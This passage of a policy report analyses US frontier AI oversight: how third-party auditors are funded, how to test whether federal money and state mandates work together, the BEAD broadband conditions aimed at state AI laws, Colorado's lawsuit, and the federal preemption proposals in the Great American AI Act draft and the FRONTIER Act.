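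Federal money could reduce this dependence, but so could a different way of collecting fees. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, whose independent administrator would choose and pay the auditors. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Such a fund would pay for the auditors without federal money, which weakens the case for permanent federal support.

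Federal and industry money can also be combined. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and committees independent of these sponsors evaluate its projects. An AI version could use developers' fees to pay for audits and federal money to develop audit methods and train auditors. It would need protection from both political pressure and company influence.

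Auditors still need access from developers even when their funding comes from another source. Testers who rely on voluntary access have to "stay on [developers'] good side", as Chan put it. A law that guaranteed access would help with this in a way that a grant can't, as long as developers couldn't punish an unfavourable report by giving the auditor less access next time.

#### Weak federal standards

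A poor federal method could make a state law less effective. Suppose Illinois auditors would otherwise design demanding tests of whether a developer can control its agents. NIST then publishes an easier test, developers argue that it is now the accepted best practice, and the auditors adopt it. Federal money and the state law together would then achieve less than the state law alone, so the value of I would be negative.

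California's equivalence rule protects its incident reporting from this problem, but it doesn't cover test methods. Under Connecticut's pilot programme, companies that pass a voluntary assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, Kalkar and colleagues report. A weak test might therefore help a company defend itself against people its product had harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

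States can reduce this risk by treating federal methods as a minimum, letting auditors go further, and requiring them to explain when a federal test isn't enough to answer the question they are assessing. Audits would be somewhat less uniform, but the methods are too immature for a state to rely on a single one.

### How to test for an interaction

#### What to record

The number of tests is the easiest outcome to record, but it needs to be paired with measures of quality, such as the days and type of access that testers received, the serious flaws they found and the share that developers fixed before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends tracking how much audit capacity exists and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

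Some forensic laboratories measure skill more directly by slipping test cases with known answers into routine work, so that examiners don't know which cases are real. Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. A federal laboratory could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and count how many audit teams find it. This would measure the auditors' skill without having to measure the industry's safety.

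Incident reports are much harder to interpret. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If reported incidents rise in later years, it could be because AI has become more dangerous, or because developers have become better at monitoring or more willing to report. Federal money and state laws are both meant to improve detection, so reported incidents might well increase if the combination works.

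#### Start dates that don't separate the companies

The state laws take effect in stages, from SB 53 in January 2026 to Illinois's framework and audit duties in January 2028. Staggered dates help in a study of smart meters because a state that acts late can serve as a comparison for one that acts early. They are less useful for AI because the same few companies fall under all three laws and are unlikely to behave differently in each state. A regression would count California and Ohio as separate cases even though the same developers were using the same practices in both.

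Companies may also change their practices before the law requires it. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires one. If several run one, a comparison of 2027 with 2028 will understate the law's effect. Models will also have changed by then, and a new federal budget would affect every developer at once.

Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold are the obvious comparison group because most of the duties don't apply to them, but they differ from the largest companies in staff, models and press attention. Both groups also rely on the same pool of testers. If an audit duty takes up most of the testers' time, small developers will find it harder to get their models tested, and the comparison will make the law look more effective than it is.

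#### Too few companies for a regression

Even an ideal experiment would struggle with so few developers. Suppose the government could assign eight of them at random, two to each combination of money and mandate. Let σ be the usual spread in the outcome between similar developers, measured as a standard deviation. The variance of each group's average is σ²/2. The interaction combines four of these averages, so its standard error is

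√(4 × σ²/2) ≈ 1.4σ

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a study to have a good chance of detecting it. The interaction would therefore have to be around four standard deviations, which is large enough to see without a regression. Detection would be even harder in practice, because nationwide laws leave the groups without a mandate almost empty.

#### Designs that could work

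Researchers could compare risks instead of companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover AI help with weapons and cyberattacks, but not users' emotional dependence on AI. A federal agency could list 20 risks, half of them covered by state law, and choose by lottery which ones get money for better test methods. Researchers would then compare how many more flaws testers found, and developers fixed, across the four combinations of funding and state coverage. With five risks in each group, the study could still detect only a very large interaction between funding and state law, about 2.5 standard deviations. Testers might also move from unfunded risks to funded ones, which would exaggerate the effect of the money.

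Measuring only what money adds where a law already applies would be easier. If a state passed the testing duty in the example, ten releases a year would give 40 over four years. An agency could randomly choose half of them for a second, federally funded test. The smallest difference the study could detect would then be about 0.9 standard deviations, or somewhat more if releases from the same developer have similar flaws. The study would not estimate the full interaction, but it would show what federal money adds while the state laws remain in force, which is what matters for a federal budget.

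For now, case studies would provide the most evidence. Researchers could follow one federal method from publication into company frameworks and Illinois audits, and check whether any developer changed its practices as a result. They would need to record how each company tests its models before January 2028, because this will be hard to reconstruct once the audits begin.

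## Federal funding conditions and preemption of state AI laws

Federal money weakens a state mandate when the state has to give up the mandate to get the money. The Recovery Act grants had the opposite effect, because investor-owned utilities generally needed their state's cooperation to use them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use broadband grants to discourage state AI laws. Members of Congress have since proposed directly replacing some of those laws with federal duties.

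### From a list of laws to a lost grant

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 to connect places without fast internet. A formula divides its $42.45 billion among the states, based mainly on how many locations lack access. In June 2025 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, made states choose internet providers again under rules meant to lower costs, and stopped approving other uses, such as digital literacy classes. These changes freed an estimated $21 billion (McGrail 2026, *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*). Officials call this money the non-deployment funds.

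Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, targets the remaining money. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. NTIA then had to issue a notice barring states with listed laws from receiving this money, as far as federal law permits. The order also told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.

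The order doesn't define "onerous", so Commerce has wide discretion over which states lose money. The order singles out only Colorado's law, for banning "algorithmic discrimination". But Commerce's list must also cover laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Commerce could use that clause against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act if it decided that requiring developers to publish a safety framework was compelled speech.

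The sums are large for some states. By McGrail's figures, West Virginia's share of the remainder is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion annual budget.

A listed state can't have both the broadband money and its AI law, so the two can't complement each other. The money also does nothing for AI safety by itself, so with AI safety as the outcome in the interaction formula, Y(money only) equals Y(neither). A state that repeals its law to get the grant loses whatever safety the law provided but gets better broadband, which its residents may well prefer.

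The exchange could still be bad for the country. SB 53 affects how developers behave everywhere, while a broadband grant to California pays for connections in California. A legislature that considered only its own residents could reasonably give up a law worth more to the nation than the grant.

Beyond broadband funding, the order tells all agencies to consider making their discretionary grants conditional on a state either having no conflicting AI law or signing a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasts. If an agency funded technical staff in state AI offices on those terms, a state that had agreed not to enforce its reporting law could hire specialists to review reports but could not require the reports during the grant.

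### What the government has withheld

Most agencies missed the order's deadline of March 11, 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reported that the Justice Department set up its task force in January, but that by late June Commerce had published neither the list of laws nor the broadband notice. On June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion was on hold.

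That delay affected every state, including those with no AI law, so it wasn't a penalty for regulating AI. It may still have discouraged legislators from passing AI laws, because they knew a new law might later cost their state money.

In September, NTIA began taking applications for some of the remaining money, to serve locations that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). NTIA left other uses for a later notice. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting for that notice at the end of the month. On December 8, Broadband Breakfast (2026), a trade publication, announced a discussion of new BEAD guidance. If the guidance applies the AI condition, states will have something definite to challenge.

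### California's dispute over Condition 50

California is disputing how far the conditions on a broadband grant can affect state law. Those conditions don't concern AI, and they apply to BEAD's main deployment money, not to the $20 billion remainder.

In November 2025, NTIA added a term called Condition 50. A state that takes the money must stop enforcing certain broadband rules against participating internet providers anywhere in the state, even outside the funded projects. The rules include net neutrality, which requires providers to treat all websites and apps equally, and any price regulation. The restriction lasts 14 years and also covers future laws, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

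California was the last state to accept its grant (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). It took the $1.4 billion in November 2026 but said it would stand by its net neutrality law. It also wants to enforce its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which oblige a phone company to serve anyone in its area who asks (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040, more than eleven times the grant. This is an upper estimate from an opponent of the terms.

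California's utility commission told NTIA that it could not waive duties that state law imposes or make promises for other bodies that enforce the rules. NTIA replied that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement", according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Barbara van Schewick, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the commission's letter preserves California's legal arguments but doesn't change the terms.

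Agreements not to enforce AI laws could face the same difficulty. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, so a promise from an agency that receives a federal grant might not bind the Attorney General.

### What the Supreme Court allows

Congress may attach conditions to federal money, within limits that the Supreme Court set in three main cases. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), it held that Congress must state a condition "unambiguously", so that states know what they are accepting. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it upheld a law that withheld 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and listed the tests for such conditions. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the programme.

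McGrail applies these tests to the AI condition. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, but concedes several points to the administration:

| Test | The AI condition | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the general welfare | Promoting AI plausibly qualifies | Administration |
| Gives states clear notice | The BEAD statute never mentions AI | States |
| Relates to the programme's purpose | AI applications need fast networks, but so do many others | Unclear |
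| Doesn't break another constitutional rule | Depends on the wording of the notice | Probably the administration |
| Doesn't coerce states | At most 2% to 3% of a state's yearly spending, against over 10% in *NFIB* | Administration |

The states' best argument is lack of notice, because a state that joined the programme in 2021 could not have learned from the statute that its AI laws would affect its funding. The administration can reply that states will learn of the AI condition from its broadband notice before they decide whether to take the remaining money. But under *Pennhurst* the condition has to come from the statute, or from rules that the statute clearly authorises.

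Coercion is a weaker argument, but it could still succeed. The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget, so West Virginia's 2.8% falls between the shares in *Dole* and *NFIB*. States could also point out that Congress had already allotted the broadband money by formula, just as it was already paying for Medicaid in *NFIB*.

Congress wrote the conditions at issue in all three cases. It wrote no AI condition for BEAD, so a court would probably first ask whether the statute allows NTIA to add one.

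The administration seems to base its answer on the statute's approval rules, which allow NTIA to approve a state's spending plan only if it is in "the public interest" and serves the purposes of the act. The administration's argument is that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so state laws that burden AI make the networks less valuable. Roth told the subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" and promised that NTIA's decision would comply with the law.

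McGrail replies that those rules concern how a state plans to spend its grant, not what other laws it has. Congress fixed each state's share by formula and ordered NTIA to redistribute unused money by the same formula, which would mean little if the agency could exclude states for unrelated reasons. The administration's reading also has no clear limit, because under it NTIA could withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, which also uses the internet.

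This seems the better reading of the statute, and recent history supports it. In 2025 the Senate considered a moratorium on state AI laws. House Democrats opposed it partly because it used infrastructure money as leverage, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That vote doesn't bind a court, but it weakens the argument that Congress had already authorised such a condition in 2021.

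States might still struggle to get a ruling. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the law normally used to challenge agency decisions. It sends disputes to one federal court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless corruption or similar misconduct produced it. States would have to argue that an order beyond NTIA's powers isn't a decision under the statute at all, or rely on constitutional claims, which courts are reluctant to treat as barred.

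Courts have ruled on other conditions that the administration attached to grants. In July 2026 California was resisting a demand that states change their election laws to receive public safety money, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) said the administration had repeatedly lost such cases. Those rulings are encouraging for the states, but each depends on the statute governing that grant, so they don't settle what NTIA can do with BEAD.

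### Colorado's lawsuit and other pressure on states

A lawsuit can change a state law even when no federal funding is at stake. Colorado's 2024 AI act concerned automated decisions about individuals, not frontier safety. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department joined.

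Accounts differ on what the court then did. Jung says the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later and calls this the task force's first win. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled on the suits. Both accounts could be right if the judge only made the agreed pause official, without deciding whether the act was constitutional.

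Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It relies on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits alone don't explain the change, because Polis had reservations about the original act from the start and the legislature had already postponed it.

A letter from the administration may have been enough to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. The bill, by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on AI did not keep him from winning.

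The order also gives two federal commissions a role. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory would be hard to use against SB 53 in any case, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't require any change to a model's answers.

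The Federal Communications Commission could affect SB 53 more directly. The order directs the commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, but only after Commerce publishes its list. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, have already objected.

In March 2026 the White House used a legislative framework to ask Congress for a law that would preempt state rules on developers' liability and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Congress has much firmer authority to displace state laws than any of these agencies.

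### A three-year bar on state laws

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but still let them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal versions of the duties in those laws would apply instead, and state attorneys general could enforce them.

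The draft asked more of developers than the state laws do. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. CAISI would license the auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The discussion draft would also give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, ten times what Congress gave CAISI in 2026 and somewhat more than the estimated budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

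The audit duties and the bar on state laws would expire together unless Congress renewed them. That would force Congress to look again at a fast-changing technology. It would also make building an auditing firm risky, because the firm's guaranteed customers might disappear after three years.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It borrows its computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, a state law.

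Its duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
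| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification body |

Counting spending as well as revenue would bring in well-financed laboratories that sell too little to meet SB 53's $500 million revenue test.

The yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own framework. The verification body would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. SB 53 does not give California the power to issue such orders.

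The bill would also require reports of more incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require death or injury, so it would apparently have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. California might argue that duties already in force when Congress acted aren't "new" and so aren't preempted.

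States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore presumably continue, since it relies mainly on such laws. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they seem to fall outside the three areas.

The clause might leave in place a state rule requiring every frontier model to have a kill switch, because such a rule isn't about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, while displacing much lighter duties. The June draft would probably have blocked the rule, because it covered any law aimed at model development.

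States might also have to stop enforcing their laws months before the federal duties begin. Large developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish a framework and arrange an audit, but Section 9 includes no matching delay.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

Preemption can set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which permits them. Both the June draft and section 9(b) set a ceiling within the areas they cover. On November 19 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

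The November elections improved the prospects for a floor, because Democrats will control the House from January. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends. But President Trump could veto a floor, and the 2025 order calls for a national framework that forbids conflicting state laws.

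Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but only when somebody was hurt, while the federal rule allowed several days but covered every loss of control. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would preserve the 24-hour deadline for injuries and the broader federal definition, but developers would then have to follow parts of both laws.

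### What each design leaves for federal money

The energy cases combined federal money with state mandates, but a federal duty can also create the demand for tests that makes federal funding useful. What matters is whether a preemption law replaces the state duties it removes:

| Design | Duties on frontier developers | What federal money could complement |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 order's funding conditions | Disappear in states that give up their laws | Only laws in states that refuse the money |
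| Preemption with no federal duties | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary testing |
| Great American AI Act draft | Federal framework and six-monthly audits, for three years | Federal audits, until they expire |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Federal framework, audits and verification | Training for verifiers; state staff who enforce the federal rules |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | The same, plus stricter state duties | Both federal and state duties |

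If money and a mandate are complementary, removing the mandate does more damage when the money is in place. The loss is Y(both) − Y(money only) with federal money and Y(mandate only) − Y(neither) without it, and the difference between the two is I. In the earlier invented example of ten releases and four tests, repealing the testing duty would mean one fewer test a year without federal money and six fewer with it. Congress would therefore waste much of a larger CAISI budget if it also removed the state duties without replacing them.

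The FRONTIER Act avoids this by creating federal demand for verifiers. It would probably face the same shortage of qualified people as the state laws. To detect such a shortage, the bill requires yearly reports on whether there are enough licensed bodies, but the July summary mentions no grants to train qualified people. Money for state offices would still be useful, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal duties, and they would need specialists who understand those reports.

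### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard say that differing state rules make it harder to build AI in America. The 2025 order warns of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which it says is worst for start-ups. It also objects that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also argues for one rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

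The FRONTIER Act's sponsors emphasise both clarity and safety. Trahan said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, praised "uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill uses licensed verifiers instead of writing detailed technical rules into law.

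The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53, which exempts small companies from most of its duties. The argument about borders is stronger, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and only Californians elected the legislators whose rules now affect developers nationwide. A national regulator could also use classified information and order a dangerous model offline across the country, neither of which a state can do well.

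### The case for state authority

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling". He described state lawmakers as a "backstop for tech accountability". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

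Others object to the method. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, said that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Some companies also want limits on preemption. Anthropic, for example, has argued that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

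The July version of the FRONTIER Act does fairly well on Steinhauser's test on paper, since its audits, incident reports and emergency powers go further than SB 53. Its weakness is how much it depends on one administration. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers, and only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The appointed official could also raise the thresholds for coverage by regulation, but the bill gives no power to lower them. If a state thought the federal government was neglecting these duties, a ceiling would let it sue developers under the federal rules but not write stronger ones, while a floor would let it do both.
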